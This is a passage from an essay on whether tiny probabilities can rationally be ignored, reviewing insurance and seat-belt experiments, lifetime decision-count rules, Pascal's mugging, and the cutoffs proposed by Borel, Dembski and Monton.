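Even a real plateau could have another cause. Neugebauer mentions the psychologist Lola Lopes's suggestion that people won't pay a price that would lose them money more than half the time. Half of all rounds pay just €1, so such a person would pay at most €2, however large the top prize. This fits the Hannover auction well, but not the restaurant, where the median rose to €3. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in *People neglect small probability events*, doubts that people generally neglect chances below 5% and suspects that they instead limit how many possibilities they consider at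 once. If he is right, people might take a 1 in 64 chance seriously when it is the only one on offer but overlook it when it is seventh on a list.

### Paying nothing or paying too much

In insurance experiments, people usually face one possible loss, so a long list of risks can't explain their choices. Slovic and colleagues (*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, 1977) found that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One of the two explanations they discussed is that people refuse to protect themselves against losses whose probability is below some threshold.

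People's offers for insurance don't fall to zero at about the same probability, as they should if everybody had roughly the same threshold. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money to insure against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid zero and others bid far more than the expected 4 cents, so an average would describe neither group. Bids split the same way when the loss was raised to $40, for an expected loss of 40 cents. That split lasted through 50 rounds, so lack of practice was not the cause.

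The split persists when the stakes are higher and the probabilities smaller. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) reports a later experiment in which many people would again pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When people were given only vague information about the probability, making it 1,000 times higher had almost no effect on what they would pay. How much they worried mattered far more than how likely they thought the loss was. It is hard to find a cutoff in this behaviour, because someone who ignores risks below a cutoff and otherwise maximizes expected utility should pay nothing for either of the two risks when both are below it, and far more for the larger one when both are above it.

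The largest of these studies comes closest to Buffon's number. Robinson and Botzen (2018), in *The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern*, asked 1,041 Dutch homeowners what they would pay to insure against a flood that would do €60,000 of damage. The probability started at 1 in 10,000 a year and rose in steps to 95%. The researchers set aside 59 people who would not pay at any step. Of the other 982:

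- 79.7% would pay something at 1 in 10,000, where the expected loss is €6;
- 13.3% would pay only once the risk reached 1 in 1,000;
- 3.8% would pay only once it reached 1 in 100.

So about three-quarters of the whole sample gave some weight to a risk that Buffon said must count as zero. Nobody asked them about smaller risks, so we don't know where they would have stopped. People who worried about floods, or expected to regret being uninsured, tended to have lower thresholds, while education and income made no difference. Some answers were careless, since 46.4% of the 982 at least once offered more to insure against a smaller risk than a larger one.

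How a researcher asks the question also matters. In *Black Swan Protection*, Ozdemir and Morone (2012) had 96 students in Jena earn money and then face a 1% or 0.5% chance of losing all or half of it. They offered 48 of the students insurance at a price equal to the expected loss. When the chance of loss was 1%, 79.2% bought it. When the chance was 0.5%, 70.8% bought it if they could lose everything, and 62.5% if they could lose half.

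The other 48 people had to name a price for removing the risk, and the probability hardly affected their answers. Those who had earned 500 units offered an average of 179 to remove a 1% chance of losing everything, which is 36 times the expected loss. When the chance was 0.5%, they offered 194.

Ozdemir and Morone also asked the students for the smallest probability at which they would buy insurance. The average answers ranged from 3.7% to 9%, well above the risks that most of those offered insurance had just paid to remove. A few extreme answers may have pulled the averages up. Still, the stated thresholds did not help predict what people bought or how much they offered.

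### When ignoring a risk makes sense

Some people ignore small risks, and sometimes they are right to. This supports a cutoff only if they are right because the probability is small. Kunreuther and Pauly (2001), in *Ignoring Disaster*, give a different reason. Learning about a risk and comparing insurance policies takes time and effort, and a person who maximizes expected utility will not bother when the expected benefit is too small to justify the effort.

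For example, suppose that it takes $20 worth of time to investigate a policy, and that insurance is worth 20% of the expected loss to the buyer, over and above the premium. With a possible loss of $100,000, investigating pays only if the probability is above p, where

0.2 × p × 100,000 = 20, so p = 1 in 1,000.

If the possible loss is $10 million, p falls to 1 in 100,000. The person's threshold falls as the stakes rise. A cutoff for ignoring small probabilities has to stay the same however high the stakes, or it won't stop anyone from paying the mugger. So if people neglect small risks for Kunreuther and Pauly's reason, their neglect doesn't support a fixed cutoff at one in a million or anywhere else.

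Other people neglect risks because they can't judge them. Kunreuther and Pauly describe an experiment in which people rated the safety of an imaginary chemical plant in New Jersey. Each person was given a probability of death of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million, and the three groups gave similar ratings. To ignore only risks below one in a million, a person would need to tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million.

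How a risk is presented can also change how people respond to it. Robinson and Botzen describe an experiment in which people rated a 33% chance of a flood within 40 years as more serious than a 1% chance each year, although the two are the same risk. In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) suggest that presenting the risk over a longer period might get more people to buy flood insurance, but they consider it an open question whether the effect lasts.

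So many things influence what people do that their behaviour yields a wide range of figures. Bids in Neugebauer's game suggest that people stop caring at about 1 in 32, while most Dutch homeowners would still pay at 1 in 10,000. Millions of Americans pay $2 for a Powerball ticket with a 1 in 292 million chance of the jackpot, and some of them surely have no insurance against a much likelier flood. To pick one figure, we would need to know which of these people are responding sensibly, and we can't learn that from their behaviour.

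### Looking both ways

Lewis has one more example, which leads him to qualify his own figure. He estimates the risk of crossing a road in Britain without looking, assuming about 2,000 serious injuries a year, 70 million people and one crossing per person per day. The average risk per crossing is

2,000 ÷ (70,000,000 × 365) ≈ 0.08 in a million.

He then supposes that not looking makes an injury 100 times as likely, which raises the risk per crossing to about 8 in a million, or 1 in 128,000. That is below Buffon's cutoff and even Daniel Bernoulli's 1 in 100,000, so both would have to say that a pedestrian has no reason to look. But parents are right to teach small children to look. Someone who never did would make 29,200 crossings in 80 years and have about a 20% chance of a serious injury. If the whole country stopped looking, injuries would rise from 2,000 a year to 200,000.

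A cutoff of one in a million does better, but only on Lewis's rough assumptions. If people cross eight roads a day instead of one, the same 2,000 injuries come from eight times as many crossings, and the risk of not looking falls to just under one in a million per crossing. Under the cutoff, nobody would then have a reason to look, although the yearly danger would be the same.

Lewis recognizes that a precaution can be worth taking as a whole even if it can be sliced into parts that each look negligible. He therefore suggests a looser standard, under which a risk is not Pascalian if its probability reaches one in a million on "at least one reasonable way to slice it". Looking both ways easily meets this standard, because the lifetime risk is 20%. But Lewis gives no rule for deciding which ways of slicing are reasonable, and without one we can't tell from his standard whether a daily risk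 is large enough to count.

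## Counting the decisions in a lifetime

A cutoff could apply to the risk of a single crossing or to the risk of a lifetime of crossings. One way to choose between them is to count how often the same kind of choice will come up, and to ignore an outcome only if it will probably never happen on any of those occasions. The cutoff would then depend on a number that people can at least estimate, rather than on how much they fear the outcome or would pay to avoid it.

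### Less than once in a lifetime

Kaj Sotala's *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* proposes such a rule, starting from a common defence of expected utility. A 10% chance of a dollar has an expected value of 10 cents, and someone who takes ten such deals will on average end up with a dollar. Few deals repeat exactly, but a person who accepts every deal with a good expected value can still count on the gains and losses to average out.

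In Pascal's mugging they don't. Sotala imagines a mugger who promises 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives, and a victim who puts the chance of his delivering at 10⁻²¹. If the victim could take such a deal every second for 60 years, he would take about 1.9 billion of them, and the chance that even one paid off would be about 2 in a trillion. Sotala therefore suggests ignoring a probability p when

N × p < 1,

where N is the number of deals with that probability that a person can make in a lifetime. N × p is the average number of times the outcome will happen over all those deals.

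He tests the rule on a world that lasts 1,000 units of time, where an agent picks one action and repeats it until the end.

| Action | Time per attempt | Chance of success | Expected utility per attempt | Expected successes | Value under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 in 3 | 2 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 1 in 100 trillion | unimaginably large | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 2 | 4,000 |

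The rule rejects B, as Sotala wants, and picks C. But C's results hardly average out. Its 200 attempts have a 13% chance of producing no success, while A is very likely to end within 10% of its expected 2,000. The number of successes typically misses its average by about √(Np), a proportional error of 1/√(Np), so getting that error down to 10% takes about 100 expected successes. If a probability deserves weight only when results average out, the limit should be closer to 100 expected successes than to 1.

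Sotala admits that a limit of 1 is probably too high, because people who followed it wouldn't wear seat belts. He replaces it with a variable, R, so that people ignore p when N × p < R. A risk-averse person might set R at 0.001. He wanted R to depend on a person's attitude to risk, but not on how good or bad the outcome is, since a mugger can always raise the stakes. He couldn't find an objective way to set R and asked his readers for ideas.

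Treating a low R as caution is also odd, because a low R makes a person chase rarer prizes as well as guard against rarer disasters. A cautious person would presumably want a low R for losses and a high one for gains.

### A budget for ignored risks

A stricter version of the idea treats the limit as a budget. Suppose a person wants the total probability that something he has ignored will ever happen to stay below d. If he makes N decisions and ignores one outcome in each, he can achieve this by ignoring only outcomes for which

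p < d/N.

This works because the chance that at least one of N events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. N now counts all of his decisions, while in Sotala's rule it counts only deals with the same probability.

Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day and makes one decision a minute for 80 years makes

N = 60 × 16 × 365 × 80 ≈ 28 million decisions.

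| Decisions counted | N | Cutoff if d = 1 | Cutoff if d = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one a day | 29,200 | 1 in 29,200 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| One person, one per waking minute | 28 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 8 billion people, one per waking minute | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻²⁰ |

One decision a minute is a guess, and counting one a day instead raises the cutoff by a factor of 960. Enlarging the group matters far more. With either of the cutoffs based on one person's waking minutes, Pascal refuses Bostrom's mugger, whose chance of delivering was 10⁻¹⁶. With the cutoffs for 8 billion people, he hands over his wallet. (Borel also multiplied by the size of the human population, starting from a different figure.)

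The formula needs a correction, because people ignore many outcomes at once. During any minute of a walk, a person might be hit by a falling branch, a runaway lorry or a piece of an aeroplane. If he ignores 1,000 such outcomes at every decision, he needs a cutoff of about 4 × 10⁻¹³ to keep their total probability over his lifetime below 1%. Limiting the total probability that he ignores at each decision would be safer than limiting the probability of each outcome separately.

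The budget's one advantage is that people can judge it more easily than a tiny probability. Hardly anyone has a view on whether 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ is small enough to ignore, but most people can say something about whether they would accept a 1% chance of being harmed by a danger they ignored. However, the formula doesn't justify choosing 1% over 0.1% or 5%, or explain why anybody should use up the budget. If a person can remove a risk with almost no money or effort, the fact that it fits within his budget is no reason to keep it.

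### Seat belts by the trip and by the lifetime

Few American motorists wore seat belts in the 1970s, although most knew that belts prevent injuries. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) suggested that people were considering one trip at a time. They estimated that one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Each safe trip without a belt reinforces the habit of not wearing one. People also can't worry about everything, and they already ignore the possibility that a lift will fall or a television will explode.

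The same risks look different over 50 years of driving, at about 800 trips a year:

- **Death:** 1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.1%
- **At least one disabling injury:** 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

Over 40,000 trips, the expected number of fatal accidents is 0.011 and the expected number of disabling injuries is 0.4. Both are below 1, so these motorists would have ignored both risks if they had followed Sotala's original rule.

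The budget version does better. Suppose a belt prevents half of deaths and half of disabling injuries. It then lowers the chance of death by 1 in 7 million per trip, or about 0.6% over a lifetime, and the chance of a disabling injury by 1 in 200,000 per trip. With N = 40,000 and d = 1%, the cutoff is 1 in 4 million, so the injuries count and the motorist should buckle up. The reduction in the risk of death falls below the cutoff, and he would have to lower d to below about 0.6% to give it any weight. It is strange that his reason to avoid death should depend on such a small change in the budget.

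To test whether seeing lifetime risks would change people's minds about seat belts, Slovic and colleagues recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a newspaper at the University of Oregon. One group saw the risks for a single trip and the other for a lifetime of 40,000 trips. Only 4 of the 41 people in the single-trip group (10%) thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

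The figures may not account for the whole effect, because the single-trip group also read a short argument that seat belts were unnecessary, while the lifetime group read one that they were important. A fairer test would have given people the figures alone. The students were also only predicting their own behaviour, so Slovic and colleagues warned that the new attitudes might not last or lead anyone to buckle up.

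Later studies justified the warning. In *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials for Increasing Use*, Schwalm and Slovic (1982) tested radio and television spots telling motorists that one in three of them would suffer a serious injury. In their study of 285 people, 31% of those who received both versions reported wearing seat belts more often than before, compared with 6% of those who received no message. Observed belt use also rose, but the researchers couldn't attribute the rise to any particular message.

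In *Evaluation of the Effect of Perception of Risk Messages on Observed Safety*, Waller, Li and colleagues (1983) had a parking attendant discreetly note which volunteers were wearing seat belts. The volunteers came to three meetings, received a message at the second, and then telephoned up to 15 times to hear it again. One message used the one-in-three figure. Of the 18 people in that group who had arrived at the first meeting without a belt, 7 wore one to the third, compared with 12 of 49 in the groups whose message was about heart disease and exercise. With such small groups the difference could easily be chance, and the researchers found no significant effect overall.

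Even a large effect wouldn't have shown that the lifetime view is the right one, because a persuasive presentation can mislead.

### Single trips and whole policies

A person who maximizes expected utility doesn't have to choose between the two views. Suppose that fastening a belt takes four seconds and that a fatal crash costs a motorist 35 years of life. On each trip, he spends four seconds to gain 35 years ÷ 7 million, or about two and a half minutes. Over 40,000 trips, he spends 44 hours to gain 73 days. The ratio is the same, so he should wear the belt on either view.

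If we consider only deaths, the two sums give different answers under a cutoff of one in a million, because the cutoff treats a probability of 1 in 7 million as zero but counts 0.6% in full. The obvious remedy is to assess the whole policy, as with the daily pill that Buffon's rule would reject.

There is a good argument for considering a lifetime's decisions together. A man who ignores small probabilities and decides trip by trip whether to wear a seat belt will never wear one, so he ends up following a lifelong policy that he would have rejected as a whole. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao makes the same criticism of people who play it safe in every decision although they would prefer to take good risks consistently. He recommends resolute choice, which means choosing the best plan for a whole series of decisions and sticking to it, even when a particular step seems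 pointless by itself.

Planning ahead without that commitment doesn't help. The motorist knows that on his last trip he will see no reason to wear a belt. On the second-to-last trip, his choice won't affect the last one, so he considers only the risk of the current trip and again sees no reason to wear one. The same holds for every earlier trip, back to the first. Resolute choice prevents this because he wears the belt on each trip as part of a plan he has already judged worthwhile.

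But the result depends on which plans he may compare. Suppose he compares always wearing a seat belt with wearing one on every drive except next Tuesday's trip to the shops. The risks of death differ by only 1 in 7 million, which he treats as zero, and the second plan saves four seconds, so it is better. The same reasoning favours adding another exception, and then another, until he has given up the belt altogether.

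He could stop this by considering only simple plans, such as always or never, but some exceptions are sensible. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why People Buckle Up in Cars, But Not in Cabs* describes research on more than 100,000 car trips, led by Ian Reagan, a psychologist at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Drivers who sometimes wore seat belts wore them on 65% of their trips overall, but on more than 80% of high-speed interstate trips. They would probably be wiser to wear one every time, but someone who finds a precaution burdensome can reasonably take it more often where the danger is greater. Considering only simple plans would rule that out.

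### Which decisions, and whose

Sotala's rule has a similar problem with N. Under the rule, people count deals with the same probability, but hardly any two car trips are equally dangerous. It also makes little sense to count a motorist's risk of a crash separately from his risk of a house fire merely because the two probabilities differ. Suppose he faces 20 independent dangers, each with a 5% chance of striking once in his life. Counted separately, each has an expected number of occurrences well below one. If he ignores them all, he has a 64% chance of suffering at least one.

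A commenter on Sotala's post gave the extreme example of an unhealthy diet that adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases. Someone who considers the diseases separately will ignore them all, although he should expect to catch one. The budget version works better because it limits the total probability he can ignore. He can rank the risks he faces from least to most probable and ignore them in that order until the budget runs out. But he still has to decide first how finely to divide the risks.

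Counting over a lifetime also makes the cutoff depend on age. With a 1% budget and one decision a minute, a newborn's cutoff is 1 in 2.8 billion, while a man with one day to live has a cutoff of 1 in 96,000. Under Sotala's original rule, somebody with just one decision left would even have to ignore every uncertain outcome, because N × p is always below 1 when N is 1. A patient who will only ever be offered one operation, with a 60% chance of a cure, would have to ignore that chance.

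Another commenter objected that principles of rationality shouldn't depend on life expectancy. The length of a life might also be unclear, for instance if a person is frozen for 1,000 years and then lives for another hundred. Sotala replied that life expectancy already affects what it is rational to do. He would refuse a deal with a 99% chance of killing him immediately and a 1% chance of giving him 20 extra healthy years, but he would accept it on his deathbed. He is right about the deal, but expected utility explains it without any cutoff, since a dying man has almost nothing to lose. The example shows that life expectancy affects the stakes, but it gives no reason to think that it affects which probabilities can be ignored.

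Counting only the decisions in one person's lifetime is also too narrow when many people face the same choice. A commenter illustrated this with an "Inverse Lottery" for 10,000 people. One ticket holder, chosen at random, must pay $20,000, and each of the others receives a dollar. Anyone who plays once and ignores a chance of 1 in 10,000 will take a ticket, because the dollar seems free. The organizer pays out $9,999 and collects $20,000, so the players as a group are certain to lose $10,001. Nearly all of them will be pleased with the rule, but the group would have done better to agree beforehand that nobody should play.

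Zhao would count everyone's decisions, arguing that a person who wants everyone to follow a rule but makes an exception for himself fails to treat others as his equals. This solves the lottery problem, because 10,000 players who each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of loss can expect one loss between them. But if we count the decisions of all 8 billion people alive, the cutoff falls to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ or lower, which is low enough that Pascal pays the mugger. Counting future generations would lower the cutoff further.

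Sotala wondered whether to count one person's decisions, the whole species' or something else. He noticed that a gamble that an individual almost always loses may still help spread his genes, because a few of the many people who carry them will win. A donor who makes a tiny contribution to a joint effort, such as reducing the risks from AI, also has to decide whose contributions to count. A cutoff based on one person's decisions lets us ignore the mugger but makes the lottery look like free money. A cutoff based on all of humanity's decisions avoids the lottery problem but doesn't let us ignore the mugger.

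### Dangers that strike only once

A limit of one expected occurrence is especially hard to defend when the occurrence is death. If N is large, a person who runs a risk of death just under 1/N on each of N occasions has about a 63% chance of dying on one of them. Sotala's original rule would let him ignore that danger. The averaging argument also fails here, because it depends on later gains making up for earlier losses, as when a gambler wins back his money, and a person who dies can't make up the loss.

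A commenter offered a different reason for the limit, based on the median outcome, which is the middle one when all the ways a life could go are ranked from worst to best. A lifelong policy of paying muggers will almost certainly leave a person poorer and bring no benefit. A policy of guarding against common dangers will probably leave him better off, because the probabilities of those dangers add up over a lifetime. So some cutoff should produce the best median outcome, and a person who knew all the probabilities could in principle calculate it.

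This is a better argument than averaging, since it applies to a single life and explains what is wrong with paying the mugger. But it also counts against wearing seat belts. On the 1978 figures, two-thirds of motorists would get through 40,000 trips without a disabling injury. If injury on the road were the only danger they faced, the median motorist would escape it with or without a belt, and wearing one would only take up 44 hours of his time. The belt might improve the median outcome for someone who faced enough other dangers, but it seems implausible that the case for wearing one depends on unrelated risks such as house fires.

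Setting R at 0.001 would avoid the conclusion that seat belts aren't worth wearing. Another commenter objected that any number below 1 just stipulates where to stop worrying, which seems fair. One expected occurrence in a lifetime at least separates things that typically happen to a person from things that typically don't, and nothing comparable changes at one expected occurrence in a thousand lifetimes.

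### What happens in the long run

Zhao gives the most careful version of the long-run argument for expected utility theory. In one of his examples, an official can either save 400 of 1,000 patients for certain or take a 50% chance of saving all 1,000. Many people would choose the certain 400. But if officials face this choice 100 times and the results are independent, taking the gamble every time has less than a 3% chance of saving fewer people than always saving the 400. The gamble's expected advantage grows in proportion to the number of choices, n, while the typical size of the fluctuations grows only in proportion to √n.

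The choices don't have to be identical. Zhao concludes that anyone who isn't extraordinarily averse to risk should prefer always choosing the option with the higher expected value, provided that the series of decisions is long, the risks are independent and no single decision has stakes large enough to outweigh the rest. He accepts that the argument may not apply to people near the end of their lives, who have few decisions left, unless they consider everyone's decisions together.

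Pascal's mugging violates two of these conditions. The stakes of a promise of 10¹⁰⁰ lives far exceed those of all the other decisions a person will ever make. Repeated muggings are also unlikely to be independent, because if nobody has magic powers, every mugger's promise will fail. So the long-run argument gives Pascal no reason to pay.

The St Petersburg game is a more favourable case for Sotala. In the version that pays 2ⁿ dollars, the average winnings never converge, but after a given number of rounds they tend to be near the base-2 logarithm of that number. Someone who played 28 million rounds would typically win about $25 a round. With a cutoff of 1 in 28 million, naive discounting counts 24 tosses and values the game at $24. Buffon had a child play 2,048 rounds of the version with prizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 coins and so on. The winnings averaged 4.9 coins a round, and a cutoff of 1 in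 2,048 gives a value of 5.5. So the rule gives a sensible price for someone who will play a known number of rounds, but is little help to someone who will play once.

Sotala goes too far, though, in treating repetition as a hidden assumption of expected utility theory. The standard mathematical defence, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, does not assume it. They proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways will choose as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One of Sotala's commenters illustrated this with ice cream. Saying that vanilla is worth twice as much to someone as chocolate means that he would be equally happy with a chocolate ice cream for certain or a 50% chance of a vanilla one. This makes sense even if he only ever eats one ice cream.

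The theorem doesn't require anyone to pay the mugger either, because it allows utility to have an upper limit. Someone who rejects such a limit needs another reason to refuse to pay, and facing the choice only once isn't one. A patient who will have only one operation in his life can't rely on results averaging out, but he still has good reason to prefer the surgeon with the better record.

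## Borel and Monton: figures near one in a quadrillion

Émile Borel (1871–1956) also set his limits by counting opportunities, but for all of humanity and then for the whole universe. Borel helped to found measure theory, the branch of mathematics on which modern probability rests, and he wrote about chance for general readers for some fifty years. He wanted to know how a theory that deals only in probabilities can yield a definite statement about the world, not which gambles to accept. His answer, which he called the single law of chance, was that events whose probability is sufficiently small never occur.

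The law is a version of what philosophers now call Cournot's principle, after the French mathematician and economist Antoine-Augustin Cournot. In 1843 Cournot argued that a heavy cone cannot stand balanced on its tip. This is mathematically possible, but its probability is vanishingly small, and he thought probability theory connects to experience only by ruling out such events. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, distinguish weak and strong forms of the principle. On the weak form, a very improbable event happens very rarely over many trials. Borel held the strong form, on which a very improbable event singled out in advance will not happen on a single trial.

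The strong form covers only an event named "in advance", such as a win by a particular lottery ticket. Shafer (2024) observes in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle* that critics often reply that something improbable always happens, since somebody wins every lottery. That doesn't contradict the strong form, because nobody can name the winner before the draw.

### Borel's three scales

Borel admitted that "sufficiently small" was vague. In *Probabilities and Life* (published in French in 1943), he imagined a typist who knows no German and hits the keys at random. Nobody doubts that this typist will never produce the complete works of Goethe, but many events are more likely than that and still very unlikely. He added that the certainty we need depends on whether we are doing science or dealing with everyday life. (A creationist blog post, *Can Emil Borel's "Single Law of Chance" be used in the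 Origins debate?* (2014), reproduces the passage.) Bru, Bru and Chung (2009), in *Borel and the St. Petersburg Martingale*, describe this looseness as a deliberate policy that Borel applied even to his theorems. So his figures are rough guides to what nobody will observe.

Borel chose 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, as the cutoff on the human scale. Before the Second World War, about one Parisian in a million died in traffic on an average day, which in a city of nearly three million people means two or three deaths. Parisians went out anyway, and Borel thought people would consider a man mad if he shut himself up at home to avoid the danger.

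Borel uses Buffon's method with a better choice of risk, because Parisians could avoid it by staying at home. But a Parisian, like Condorcet's passengers to Dover, can give the risk its full weight and still go out, because he would lose a day's wages and company by staying in.

For the terrestrial scale, Borel divided by the number of people on Earth, which he rounded to a billion:

10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁹ = 10⁻¹⁵.

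If each of a billion people has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of a freak accident today, the chance that anyone has one is about one in a million, which is roughly the risk a single Parisian faces from traffic in a day.

The world had more than two billion people in Borel's time. Dividing one in a million by two billion gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which happens to be Monton's figure, and dividing it by today's 8 billion gives 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁶. Roads have also become safer, and in France they now kill roughly one person in 8 million on an average day. Starting from that rate lowers the terrestrial figure to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Bostrom's Pascal, who gives his mugger a chance of 10⁻¹⁶, keeps his wallet under every one of these cutoffs except the last, and it would be odd if safer roads obliged him to hand it over.

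The division by population has two possible interpretations. It may count opportunities. A billion people give an accident a billion chances to happen, so it has to be a billion times less likely for each person if nobody is ever to see it. This makes sense as a rule for prediction, but it doesn't help with something like an asteroid impact, which strikes everybody at once and so has only one opportunity. The division may instead weigh stakes, on the grounds that humanity matters a billion times as much as one Parisian and should tolerate only a billionth of the risk. But a cutoff that falls as the stakes rise can't stop Pascal's mugger, who can lower it by promising a larger reward.

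For the cosmic scale, Borel had a scientific question in mind. Physicists accept Newton's mechanics and the laws of light because observations keep agreeing with them. Could all that agreement be luck? According to a summary by John Stockwell, which the blog post quotes, Borel multiplied the number of observable stars by the number of observations that people could make of them:

10⁹ × 10²⁰ = 10²⁹.

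An event with a probability of 10⁻²⁹ should occur about once in 10²⁹ observations. Borel wisely set his cutoff much lower, at 10⁻⁵⁰. Astronomers now think there may be as many as 10²⁴ stars in the observable universe, which raises the number of observations to 10⁴⁴. Even then, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ would have only a one-in-a-million chance of occurring.

Borel had earlier chosen a far smaller number. Fabrice Pautot (2017), in *Has a discrete/quantum theory of probability … ever been developed?*, translates parts of a 1930 note in which Borel put the limit at 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Borel called anything below that "universally negligible" and told scientists to treat it as strictly equal to zero. When he set out the three scales in 1939, his limit for the cosmos was 10⁹⁵⁰ times as high.

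This change made no difference to the physics. A cubic centimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ molecules. The chance that all of them are in the left half at a given moment is one in 2 raised to that power, a number with more than seven quintillion digits, so either limit works for predicting what the air will do.

### Counting every event in the universe

Creationist writers later treated Borel's 10⁻⁵⁰ as a law and used it to argue against evolution. An article from the Institute for Creation Research (1999) put the chance of forming one molecule of a small protein, cytochrome c, at about 1 in 10⁷⁵. Because this is 25 orders of magnitude below Borel's figure, the article took it as a sign that the protein could not have arisen by chance, and concluded that life "was designed".

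Borel had rejected this use of his work. In a 1950 book, he wrote that the problem is too complex for us to calculate even the order of magnitude of the probability that life appeared by chance. He explained that living things come from a slow process of evolution, and that some properties of living matter prevent us from treating that process as pure chance. He compared it to the growth of a crystal. If each of 200 ions in salt water had an independent 50% chance of landing in the right place, all 200 would land correctly about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts, yet salt crystallizes whenever a rock pool dries out.

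The figure for cytochrome c has the same fault. It is the chance of assembling the protein at random, whereas natural selection keeps and builds on earlier versions that already worked. The blog post objects that Borel wrote before the discovery of DNA, and that biologists now know enough to do the calculation. They do know far more, but what they have learned doesn't show that evolution works by random assembly.

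Treating probabilities below 10⁻⁵⁰ as zero is also a mathematical mistake. Thomas Robson, in the National Center for Science Education's *Creationism and Pseudomathematics* (2000), imagines a computer that generates 100 random digits. Every possible sequence has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but the computer is certain to produce one of them. If events below 10⁻⁵⁰ had a probability of zero, the probabilities of all the sequences would add up to zero instead of one. Robson takes Borel to have meant that nobody can rationally predict such an event, at any place or time in the observable universe. This reading fits the strong form of Cournot's principle, since nobody can pick out in advance the sequence the computer will produce.

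William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, used the same method to get a much lower limit. He tried to count every event that the observable universe could have contained:

10⁸⁰ particles × 10⁴⁵ events per second × 10²⁵ seconds = 10¹⁵⁰ events.

These figures are generous. In current physics the shortest meaningful interval is the Planck time, which allows about 2 × 10⁴³ events per second. The universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so 10²⁵ seconds is more than 20 million times its age. The Institute for Creation Research article gives this ratio as a billion. Using the Planck time and the universe's actual age gives a product of about 10¹⁴¹.

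Dembski concluded that nobody can reasonably attribute a specified event to chance if its probability is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰. That limit is hard to fault as a bound on what blind trial and error could achieve. But evolution is not blind trial and error, so Dembski's limit is no better an argument against it than Borel's was. WordDisk's *Universal probability bound* adds that Borel considered a probability negligible only relative to a model of a particular physical system.

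Someone looking for a cutoff might still find these limits attractive because they depend on facts about the universe rather than on anyone's temperament. But the lower limits exclude very little. The table shows the results of naive discounting for the game that pays 2ⁿ dollars and for Bostrom's mugger.

| Cutoff | Where it comes from | Value of the St Petersburg game | Does Pascal pay the mugger? |
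|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Daily traffic deaths in Paris | about $19 | No |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | The same, divided by a billion people | about $49 | No |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | Stars and observations, with a wide margin | about $166 | Yes |
| 10⁻¹⁵⁰ | Every event in the universe | about $498 | Yes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | Borel's limit in 1930 | about $3,321 | Yes |

Pascal thinks his mugger is 10³⁴ times more likely to keep his promise than an event at the threshold of Borel's cosmic scale is to happen. We can be confident that an event will never happen anywhere only if it is extraordinarily improbable, and the payoffs in most of the gambles that trouble decision theorists are far more likely than that.

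### Fifty tails in a row

Monton, who argued for a cutoff in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, got his number from coin tosses. He treats 50 tails in a row from a fair coin as an event with probability zero. He puts his own cutoff at 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he regards the choice as subjective within reason. The relevant probabilities are

2⁻⁵⁰ ≈ 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 1 in 1.1 quadrillion, and

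2⁻⁵¹ ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 1 in 2.3 quadrillion.

The cutoff lies between them. Strictly speaking, then, 50 tails in a row is nearly twice as likely as anything that Monton's figure lets him ignore. The figure does fit the St Petersburg game, where the prize for a first head on toss 51 requires 50 tails and then a head. Its probability is 2⁻⁵¹, so a player with this cutoff ignores it, and every larger prize too. (Taken together, though, those prizes have a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, which is above the cutoff.)

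Why 50 tails, and not 30 or 60? Suppose that someone tosses a coin once a second for 80 years, without stopping to sleep. He makes about 2.5 billion tosses. Each new run of 50 tails needs a head followed by 50 tails, so the number of runs he should expect is

2.5 billion × 2⁻⁵¹ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶,

or about a one-in-a-million chance of seeing even one. The next table gives the same calculation for other lengths, and for 8 billion people all tossing together.

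| Tails in a row | Probability in a single attempt | Expected runs in one person's 80 years | How often 8 billion people would see one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 1,200 | thousands of times a second |
| 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1.2 | almost four times a second |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 0.001 | every 5 minutes |
| 50 | 1 in 1.1 quadrillion | 0.000001 | every 3 days |
| 60 | 1 in 1.2 quintillion | 0.000000001 | every 9 years |

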